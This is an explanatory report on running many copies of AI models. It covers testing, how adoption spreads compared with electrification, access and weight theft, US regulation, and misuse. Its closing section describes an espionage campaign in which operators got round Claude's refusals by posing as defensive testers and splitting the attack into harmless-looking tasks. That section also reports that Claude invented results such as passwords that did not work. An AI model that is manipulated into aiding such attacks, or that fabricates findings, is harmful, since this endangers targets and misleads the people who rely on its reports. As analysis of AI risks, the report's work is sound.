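A developer that tests one copy of a model learns something about every copy, while an employer who tests one worker learns little about the others. If 3,000 varied test sessions produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, as long as real use resembles the tests. Examining a million workers would take an employer far more work. But at a million sessions a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would still mean a thousand failures a day.

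Repairs can spread as widely as faults, because a developer that has corrected the weights can replace the model everywhere it controls. The correction may have side effects, so it also needs testing, which is harder if the weights keep changing. A developer that released a new version every five hours would have more than 30 versions to test each week. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that testing a model once before release is no longer enough if the model keeps learning.

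Copies of a model can behave differently, because their behaviour depends on their instructions and context as well as their weights. OpenAI made GPT-4o less flattering within hours by changing its system prompt. A developer can also tell one copy to write a program and another to look for faults in it without seeing the first copy's reasoning, so that the second has to assess the program independently.

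Such differences reduce shared errors, but usually only partly. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested models that turned descriptions of programming tasks into formal specifications, which are exact statements of what a program must do. When two specifications in the same language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time on one benchmark and 10% on another. Having the model write the two in different languages lowered these rates to 22% and 6%. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation experiments, making each copy's answers more random changed a team's error by about 1% at most. Giving each copy a different prompt seemed to help, but the improvement was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of methods tried.

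A check that doesn't use a model, such as Mozilla's test cases or the Lean check of the Navier–Stokes proof, can catch errors that every copy would miss. A blind spot in the weights can still affect which tests an agent runs, but it can't make a failed test pass.

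## How does a new AI capability spread, compared with earlier technologies?

A developer can give a new skill to all of a model's users within a day or two, but making it available is only an early stage in the spread of a technology. Once a technology works and people can get it, some try it, fewer come to use it intensively, and eventually organisations rebuild their work around it. With earlier technologies, this rebuilding took decades and produced much of the economic gain.

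Economists call the share of potential users who have adopted a technology the extensive margin, and the amount that each of them uses it the intensive margin. The extensive margin often follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, fastest at the midpoint and slowly again near the end. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, trace this approach to the economist Zvi Griliches, who fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn in the American Midwest in 1957. The usual formula is:

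**share of adopters = final share ÷ (1 + e^(−speed × (year − midpoint)))**

### Why factories took decades to electrify

*The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David, made factory electrification the standard example of a technology that spread slowly. Central power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but in 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines (Pethokoukis 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). Steam engines still supplied about 80% of that power (Devine 1983).

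*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electricity's share at just over 50% in 1919. The share reached about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor. The S-curve fits this history well. With a midpoint of 1919 and a speed of 0.155 a year, it gives 5% for 1900 and 82% for 1929.

Part of the delay came from the supply of electricity, which became much cheaper only after about 1914, as large regional utilities replaced small generating plants. The larger obstacle was that factory owners already had working steam- or water-powered plants, and scrapping them wasn't profitable. Many replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the overhead shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. Others used one motor for each group of machines, but neither change gained them much.

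The large gains came in the 1920s, when firms built new factories in which every machine had its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, buildings could be lighter and have a single storey. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and alter one department without stopping the whole plant. Firms needed architects and engineers who understood the new layout, and those people gained their experience one factory at a time.

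Productivity in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. David and Wright attribute the surge to electrification combined with changes in the labor market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly wages, adjusted for prices, were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which led firms to hire more carefully and keep workers longer.

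Computers followed a similar path. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity gains began to appear in the 1990s, once businesses had learned to use computers and could connect them over the internet.

### How long countries took to adopt new technologies

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Comin and Hobijn inferred when a technology arrived in each country from the shape of that country's usage curve. Use grows very quickly when a technology first reaches a country and more steadily later, so a curve that is still steep suggests a recent arrival. In their model, differences in adoption explain at least a quarter of the income differences between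 countries.

Newer technologies spread faster. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft notes that this acceleration ran through the whole two centuries, so it began long before digital technology. Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
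| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The recent figures exaggerate the acceleration. The data end in 2023, so a technology that appeared in 2009 can't yet have a lag of 45 years, and the average leaves out countries that haven't adopted it. For the 3G and 4G networks that smartphones rely on, Fink and colleagues measured how many people lived within range of a signal, which reflects access more than use. Some fairly recent inventions, such as solar power and electric cars, have still spread slowly.

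Countries may adopt a technology but use it very little. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the average technology about half as intensively as rich ones (53% by one calculation and 44% by another). For technologies invented before 1990, this gap widened with each newer technology, even as adoption lags shortened. The internet reached countries within six years on average, but by the same measure developing economies used it only 44% as intensively as rich ones.

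### Which stages AI shortens

People can use AI on devices and networks they already have. Someone with a phone and an internet connection can try a chatbot for free, and needs little training to begin because chatbots take instructions in ordinary language. By contrast, factory owners who switched to electricity had to buy motors and eventually put up new buildings, and early computer users had to buy computers.

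Later improvements spread even faster. Manufacturers had to sell a better electric motor to each factory separately, but an AI developer can put a better model behind the same interface and reach all its existing users at once. This is how the flattering version of GPT-4o reached ChatGPT's users in two days. Companies that have built a system around one model can often switch to the next with little work, as Mozilla did with its system for finding bugs.

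Users still have to discover that the model can now do something it failed at a month earlier. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026) gives some idea of how long that takes. The share of sampled Codex users who had requested at least one piece of work that would take a person more than eight hours rose from almost zero in December 2025 to over 25% in May 2026. A model estimated the length of each task, and the figures count requests whether or not the agents completed them.

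AI does less to speed up how organisations restructure. OpenAI cites a randomised experiment with 6,000 office workers in which generative AI cut the time they spent on email by about three hours a week but didn't significantly reduce their time in meetings. Workers can change how they write email on their own, but everyone in a meeting has to agree to shorten it.

AI can do some of the rebuilding itself, which an electric motor couldn't. A finance employee at OpenAI with no coding background used Codex to build a tool that turns monthly advertising forecasts into weekly and daily plans. The department would probably once have needed a programmer for this. The example is OpenAI's account of its own product, and the tool is a much smaller change than a new factory layout. But if many employees can make such changes, a company may not have to wait for specialists to redesign everything.

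### How many people use AI, and how much

OpenAI passed one billion active users in July 2026, less than four years after it released ChatGPT, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Facebook opened in February 2004 and announced its billionth user in October 2012, more than eight years later, though the article says it took six. By early December ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. More than 100 million of them pay, or about one in twelve.

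Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product in a given quarter by taking anonymised data from its own software and adjusting for differences in devices, internet access and population, according to its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The share rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). It reached 18.8% in the second, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). That is about a billion people, which is close to OpenAI's figure, though a count of all AI products' users should be higher than a count of one company's.

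If the share of the world's working-age people using AI kept rising by 2.5 percentage points every six months, it would reach half by late 2032. If it followed an S-curve towards 100%, it would reach half around the end of 2030. Two quarters of data are very little to base either projection on, but in both, AI spreads much faster than electricity did in factories, where it took about 19 years to go from 5% to 50%.

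Use varies greatly between countries. In the second quarter, the share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% in Singapore and 33.0% in the United States, which ranked 21st although it is home to several of the leading developers. It averaged 28.8% in the richer countries of the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, and the gap was growing. Internet access and devices explain part of this, so existing networks help AI spread least in the places where they are poorest.

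In these figures, someone who asks one question in a quarter counts the same as someone who directs agents all day. In OpenAI's analysis of individual ChatGPT accounts, 30.4% of messages were about work, and 45% of those asked the model to carry out a task rather than answer a question or chat. So about one message in seven asked the model to carry out a work task. The share across all of OpenAI's products is probably higher, because the analysis left out Codex and accounts provided by large employers.

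Some workers already use AI in place of other people. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said AI now does work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, studied ChatGPT messages from American workers in eight occupational groups. Excluding generic tasks such as writing emails, 43.5% of the work messages concerned tasks that traditionally belong to another occupation. For example, a salesperson might analyse customer data that would once have gone to an analyst. Such changes can happen before an employer rewrites any job description, though an analyst may still have to check the result.

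Businesses are adopting AI quickly too, but they differ widely in how much they use it. More than 2 million businesses used ChatGPT in September 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows* (2026) reported that daily users of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, had increased more than fivefold. In June, the 10% of firms that used OpenAI's products most generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as a typical firm, up from 2.6 times in January. At those firms, 19% of weekly users used skills, a feature for customising how the model works, compared with 3% at typical firms. All these firms could buy the same models, and OpenAI attributes the gap partly to differences in training, company data and the redesign of work.

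Employees seem to be adapting to AI faster than their managers. In a Microsoft survey described in Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026), 58% of AI users worldwide said they were producing work they couldn't have produced a year earlier, but only 26% said their leaders were clearly aligned on AI strategy. These are workers' opinions, collected by a company that sells AI, but they fit the pattern of individuals changing sooner than organisations.

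### The argument that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that AI would take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. They also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. Their central claim is that better AI methods have little effect until companies turn them into useful products and people change how they work, and that each of these steps has its own limits on how fast it can happen.

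Safety limits how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models are harder to test. The health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in the tests it was partly picking up diagnoses that doctors had already made. Regulators require evidence before they allow such tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes are costly.

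Some products also have to learn from experience in the real world, which can be slow. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and retraining, but took two decades because each expansion onto public roads had to be safe. Companies face a milder version of this problem. Much of what their employees know isn't written down, and privacy rules may stop them sharing data with an AI developer, so each company may have to learn by its own trial and error.

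Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against judging diffusion by the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, compared with 20% who used personal computers three years after those went on sale. But AI accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which a study they cite translated into a productivity gain of 0.125% to 0.875%. Both ends of that range imply the same simple calculation:

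**productivity gain = share of working hours that use AI × 25%**

Workers would have to use AI in a fifth of all working hours to raise productivity by 5%. Measured by its share of working hours, AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer, even though the computer was expensive.

In April 2026, OpenAI sorted more than 900 American occupations by how AI might affect them, according to Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom*. The group with the highest near-term risk of automation, which includes bookkeepers and data-entry workers, made up 18% of jobs. AI could in theory handle 90% of the tasks in these occupations, but workers were using it for less than a quarter of that. Their use of AI could therefore grow more than fourfold without any improvement in the models.

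Slow diffusion probably explains only part of the gap. A task that AI can handle in theory may not be worth giving to it if someone has to check the result, and OpenAI's usage data leave out work people did with other companies' models. But people in less exposed jobs used AI for only a third as many of the tasks it could help with, so adoption seems to be moving towards the work where AI is most useful.

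Evidence on employment is mixed. Unemployment had risen less among workers in the highest-risk occupations than among those whose jobs face the least immediate change. This may be because demand for some work grew as it became cheaper, as OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, suggests has happened with computer code. Most executives in the survey mentioned earlier had seen no effect on employment. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge substantial job losses in a few occupations, including copywriting and translation. Unemployment figures can also miss an early effect of automation, because a graduate who can't get hired as a bookkeeper doesn't count as an unemployed bookkeeper.

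The theory fits AI companies' own customers less well, because their use of AI has changed quickly. In about half a year, Codex users went from almost never requesting a day's work to doing so fairly often, and the heaviest business users tripled their lead over typical firms in five months. These are the most enthusiastic users, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how hospitals or courts will adopt AI. But it suggests that in work such as programming, where mistakes are easy to find and undo, change can take less time than the decades that factories needed. In most other fields, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of a slow reorganisation still fits the data.

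### Effects that don't wait for adoption

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that diffusion is slow, especially where safety matters, but objects that they understate AI's impact. The main reason to think they do is that some effects need hardly any diffusion. A developer, or a single customer with enough money, can direct thousands of copies of a model at one goal while everyone else carries on as before.

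Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". This is true if deployment includes a developer running a model for its own purposes. But the speed limits they describe apply to deployment across many organisations. A developer working alone avoids most of them, because it has no customers to persuade or retrain and may not need a regulator's approval. OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem without needing any mathematics department to adopt anything. The result is also evidence, at least in mathematics, against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI would far exceed human performance in relatively few real-world intellectual tasks.

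Productivity statistics would barely change if 1,000 researchers in a country with 100 million workers became a hundred times as productive. Average output per worker would rise by only about 0.1%, assuming the researchers' work counted the same as anyone else's. Their discoveries could still matter enormously. The formula based on working hours is therefore reasonable for estimating AI's effect on the whole economy, but poor for estimating what a small group can do with it.

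In a cyberattack, slow diffusion helps the attacker. Suppose 10,000 organisations run the same faulty program and install the repair along an S-curve with a midpoint of 30 days and a speed of 0.1 a day. After 60 days, about 500 are still vulnerable. An attacker with enough copies of a model could try all 10,000 on the first day. Defenders can use copies too. Mozilla found and fixed hundreds of flaws without waiting for any other company to adopt AI, but its users were protected only once they had installed the new version of Firefox.

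Effects therefore differ in how many people have to change what they do:

| Effect | Who has to change | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | The team running the copies | Computing power and checking |
| A cyberattack | The attacker | Skill of the model and speed of repairs |
| Faster AI research | A few developers | Chips and experiments |
| A new drug | Researchers, then regulators and doctors | Laboratory tests and clinical trials |
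| Higher national productivity | Most firms | Reorganisation of work |
| Changes to most jobs | Employers and workers | Reorganisation, demand and regulation |

AI research is unusual because it depends on adoption by only a few thousand people, who build the models and get them first. OpenAI's researchers were already relying heavily on agents by August 2026, when most firms had hardly begun to reorganise. Better models from that research would reach existing users through the interfaces they already have.

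Many breakthroughs fall between these extremes. Copies of a model can design a protein drug in a day without anyone outside the laboratory changing their habits, but patients benefit only after the drug passes trials, regulators approve it and a doctor prescribes it. A faster algorithm reaches people in far fewer steps, because programmers can add it to a widely used code library and ordinary software updates then deliver it to users, who don't have to learn anything.

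## Who decides how widely a model runs?

The developer makes the first decision, because it holds the weights. It can keep a model to itself, offer it to chosen customers, sell it to the public as a service, or publish the weights. Each option lets more people run copies than the one before, and nobody can reverse the publication of the weights.

| Form of access | Who can run copies | What limits the number | Can the developer withdraw access? |
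|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | The developer's chips | Yes |
| Selected customers | Organisations the developer approves | Quotas, price and the developer's chips | Yes, customer by customer |
| Public service | Anyone who can open an account | Usage limits, price and the developer's chips | Yes, for one account or for everyone |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | The user's own chips | No |

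### Use inside the developer

A developer can run thousands of copies of a model while still training it. OpenAI launched the first Navier–Stokes agents four days after it began training the model they ran on. The model was still in training on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced the proof and described it as significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra.

Ten thousand agents are a small load for a company of that size. In NVIDIA's test with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a GB300 rack ran about 4,100 agents. If OpenAI's internal model needs ten times as much hardware per agent as DeepSeek's, 10,000 agents would take about 25 racks, or 1,800 chips. NVIDIA had sold 1.5 million GB300 chips by the end of 2025, so a leading developer could probably start a run of this size without turning customers away.

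The developer also sets the conditions under which a model runs. OpenAI said it kept the agents under the same monitoring and isolation as in its other evaluations of frontier models. OpenAI can also withdraw access from its own staff, as it did in August when it restricted work on Astra for security reasons.

### Selected customers and the public

Developers sometimes limit a release because the model could do harm. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Developers also limit releases when they don't have enough chips, as OpenAI did with its Ultrafast service. In both cases, most customers may be unable to buy the best model. Artificial Analysis ranked Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon first overall in late October 2026, when only selected users could run it.

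A developer can easily withdraw access to a model when the copies run on chips it owns or rents. It can close an account, lower a quota or switch the model off. But it can't take back what the copies have already produced, such as a list of 50 security flaws that a customer used the model to find.

A public service reaches far more people but gives most of them little computing power. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has cut quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to use its models at quieter times. Some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day on tokens. At the price of Claude Opus 4.7, that buys about 5 million written tokens, slightly more than one copy produces in a day at 50 tokens per second. The same money would pay for almost six copies of Kimi K2.6. At the Opus price, $20 a month would run one copy for less than four minutes a day, although subscriptions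 set their limits differently.

### Open weights and stolen weights

After a developer publishes a model's weights, people who have downloaded them can keep using the model even if the developer stops offering it on its own servers. They can also train the model further, for example to stop it from refusing requests.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer choose who uses the model, but the number of copies each user can run still depends on their hardware. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes, and a high-end gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so a hobbyist would need 16 cards just to hold the model. A cloud company with a hundred racks could run hundreds of thousands of agents with the same weights.

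Someone who steals the weights skips every stage of release. The thief could take a model that the developer hasn't finished testing and run it without quotas, account checks or monitoring. The developer couldn't stop the stolen copies by closing accounts. A 500-gigabyte file takes 67 minutes to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. At a hundredth of that speed, which would be harder to notice, it takes less than five days. The thief still needs suitable chips and software, and gets none of the developer's later improvements.

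The FRONTIER Act is a bill in the US House of Representatives. Its July 2026 version would treat any unauthorised access to a model's weights, including theft, as a "critical safety incident" (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A new official in the Commerce Department would receive reports of such incidents, which could warn possible victims but not recover stolen weights.

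### When demand outgrows the chips

People who have permission to use a model may still be unable to afford it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the supply from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. It based the demand figure on the tokens Google processes and on an estimate for all providers together, both of which had grown about tenfold in a year.

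Epoch AI estimated how close a shortage was by applying the token use reported at Meta and Apple to every software engineer who uses AI daily, about 14 million people. They would need between 200 million and 4 billion written tokens per second. Epoch AI estimated supply at 6 billion for moderate context lengths. If the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9-fold each year, demand catches up in four to five months from the high figure and in just over three years from the low one. With Li's higher estimate of capacity growth, 4.6-fold a year, catching up takes between six months and more than four years. For very long contexts, the high figure was already eight times the supply.

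These dates are rough because the supply figure covers only Nvidia's Blackwell chips running one mid-sized model, and nobody outside the companies knows the size of the models behind the demand figures.

In a shortage, prices rise until some customers stop buying. At the standard price, a task in which Claude Fable 5.2 writes 100,000 tokens costs $4. If the price tripled, a company would still pay $12 to save an hour of an engineer's time, but a student who valued the answer at $5 would not. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models while the largest ones go to the most productive uses, such as coding. But what customers will pay depends on how much money they have as well as how useful the work is, so a clinic in a poor country could lose access to a model that would do more good there than at an advertising firm.

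Cheaper models offset much of this. The lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Even if a shortage tripled the price of every token, a smaller model could do the $4 task for about 92 cents a year later. The student would then get today's best performance for less, but would still be a year behind customers who could pay for the newest model. That delay matters little for homework, but it matters a great deal to a small software firm whose competitors have the newest model.

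### How long the best skills stay exclusive

In May 2026 the most capable open-weight model was Kimi K2.6. It scored 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. By that measure, a frontier capability took at most nine months to reach open weights. Kimi K2.6 was 8 points behind GPT-5.5, which had come out in April. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point makes engineers 9% more productive, though they suspect that figure is too high. At that rate, 8 points would double engineers' productivity.

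The lag for consumer hardware has been similar. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that one high-end gaming card could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. But benchmarks may overstate how capable small models are. In imec's coding tests, the model that fit on a single chip solved only about half as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.8.

Both lags start on the day a developer releases a model. If the developer used the model internally for three months before that, a nine-month public lag means it has a year's lead over open-weight users.

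### Will the gap close by itself?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models with small budgets will end up nearly as good as the best. They measure quality by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token, and use a standard formula:

**loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × (computation used for training)^−0.155**

No amount of computation removes the 1.7. Each tenfold increase in computation reduces the rest by 30%, so each reduction is smaller than the one before.

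In their example, a large developer and a small laboratory both start with $1,000 for training, which was enough for a leading model in 2017. The laboratory's budget stays the same, while the developer's grows 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit equally as chips get 1.4 times cheaper and training methods 2.8 times more efficient each year. The formula then gives these results:

| Years | Developer's budget | Developer's lead in loss |
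|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 |

The lead is largest at 3.3 years. After that, both models are so close to the limit that the developer gains little from its extra spending. In an older version of the formula, where computation has a weaker effect, the lead is largest at nine or ten years.

Someone who only wants to run a model catches up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, so a fixed budget pays for a model nine times as large each year. Under the Chinchilla rule, training that larger model takes 81 times as much computation. The largest training runs were growing only about fivefold a year, so the user can soon afford to run the best model available.

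The real-world evidence was mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best models at any price, and found that the gap on a test of general knowledge and reasoning had narrowed sharply. When they grouped models by size, as a rough stand-in for training budgets, the gap seemed steady or growing, but they called those data inconclusive.

A small difference in loss can also mean a large difference in useful work. If one model gets each step of a 50-step task right 99% of the time and another 95%, the first completes the task in 60% of attempts and the second in 8%. Gundlach and colleagues find the same effect in their model, where large developers keep their advantage longer on tasks with more steps.

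Their formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and training data written by models can teach skills that the text doesn't contain, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their result holds for models trained this way. This is a serious weakness because developers now rely heavily on both methods. The argument is more convincing for routine work, where a model can be good enough, than for research or competition, where a small lead may decide who wins.

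Even if every model became equally good, organizations with much more hardware could run far more copies. A company with 10,000 racks could put 10,000 times as many agents on a problem as a laboratory running the same weights on one rack.

### Rules about what a model can do

Most public rules on advanced AI concern a model's abilities and safeguards. The table shows what the main American measures cover.

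| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it regulates | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing framework | Voluntary | Abilities, tested before release | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers' own safety practices and reports | Partly |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Abilities, by approval before release | Not through the approval rule |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Abilities and the pace of development | Yes |
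| Rule on remote use of chips | In force | Computing power for Chinese companies | Yes |

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). By October, Conner, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. A company that depends on the government's goodwill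 may treat the voluntary review as compulsory, and any company that disagrees with the outcome has no published rules to appeal to.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would replace this with a formal licence. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would test it. The bill regulates what a model can do, but a developer with approval could run any number of copies.

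Developers' safety frameworks work in a similar way. Each is a company's own document stating which dangerous abilities it will test for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. California's SB 53 lets companies design these practices but requires them to disclose them, and the state checks what they report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

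Critics think companies shouldn't write their own standards. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organisations sent Senate leaders a letter asking for binding government standards (ARI, 2026). They argued that neither the public nor lawmakers could see whether companies kept their own safety commitments. Singer and colleagues' case for flexibility and the letter's case for binding rules both depend on outside checks, which were still weak in 2026. Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

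### Rules about how many copies run

The US rule on remote use of chips, in force since 19 November 2026, comes closest to limiting the number of copies. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. The Commerce Department's export office, BIS (2026), said the aim was to stop companies from getting round limits on chip shipments by renting computers in third countries. The government also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

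The rule applies whatever model the chips are running. At 4,100 agents per rack, a Chinese company that lost access to 100 racks could run about 410,000 fewer agents. It could also train less, because training needs the same chips. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, the rule could delay new open-weight models everywhere. The rule doesn't stop an American or European company from running as many copies of Kimi K2.6 as its chips allow.

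### Why internal use escapes

Regulators prefer to tie rules to a model's release because it is a public event with a date, a product and customers, all of which internal use lacks. A developer may keep training a model while its staff use it, as OpenAI did in September, when it moved its agents to a newer version partway through the run. The request for a 30-day review applied only before release, and OpenAI had not released the model. Even if OpenAI had submitted it for review on the day training began, the agents would have finished the Navier–Stokes proof 22 days before the review ended.

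Some measures do cover a company's internal use of its models. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize for the state how they have assessed catastrophic risks from internal use, though they don't have to wait for approval. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even internally, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains. Such an emergency order would depend on officials learning about the danger in time.

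The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Hashim and colleagues report that under the Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or the "inputs" it uses to develop new models. A limit on computing power for AI research would restrict how many copies of a model could do that research, and none of the other bills would directly restrict that number.

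Testing a model before internal use requires running it, so a sensible rule would let staff run a few copies for evaluation and require approval for a large run. Defining a large run by its computing power would work better than counting copies, since a developer could replace many slow copies with a few fast ones. Computing power is harder to disguise, and companies already keep records of it.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If the world's capacity to run agents keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, it will grow about tenfold in those 18 months.

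## How does copying change the dangers of misuse, loss of control and concentrated power?

Copying could let a few people carry out many attacks, let the copies overpower humanity, or let a small group rule without anyone else's help. The danger of misuse grows mainly with the number of copies and their speed. Loss of control depends most on how alike the copies are, because copies with different aims would be much easier to contain. Concentrated power depends on both how many copies there are and how alike they are, since they would have to replace many officials and soldiers, any of whom might have refused an order.

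### Skilled labour and the number of attacks

A group that wants to break into 30 organisations at once needs many skilled people, who are scarce and expensive, and most of whom don't want to commit crimes. If copies of a model supply the skill, the group needs only enough people to choose targets and check results.

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, spent ten days investigating it and banning accounts, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated from the pace and pattern of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.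 People chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

If people did 10% to 20% of the work, each hour of their labour accomplished five to ten times as much as it would have without the model. In some stages the gain was larger. Anthropic describes one in which Claude worked for one to four hours and an operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. At that ratio, one operator could supervise about 25 copies.

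Claude made many errors, often overstating its findings and sometimes inventing results, such as passwords that didn't work or discoveries that were already public. The group had to check everything Claude reported, and Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the operators pretended to work for security firms doing defensive tests and split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Dividing work among many copies makes this kind of deception easier, because each copy sees only its own part.

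Outside experts doubted the 80% to 90% figure. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen described the campaign as a hybrid of AI and human direction, and thought existing software could have been similarly efficient. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but found it frightening that the AI had largely coordinated them. The exact share matters because, with the same staff, a group can attack twice as many targets if AI does half the work and ten times as many if it does 90%.

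### From a state group to a lone operator

Other attackers soon worked in similar ways. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein scored each account on the threat it posed, how much the model contributed and the possible harm. The share that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the sample includes only accounts that left enough detail to analyse.

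An attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. The 2025 espionage group received the maximum score of 100, though its range of techniques was no wider than that of dozens of medium-risk attackers. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the software it had built around the model, which let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack by itself.

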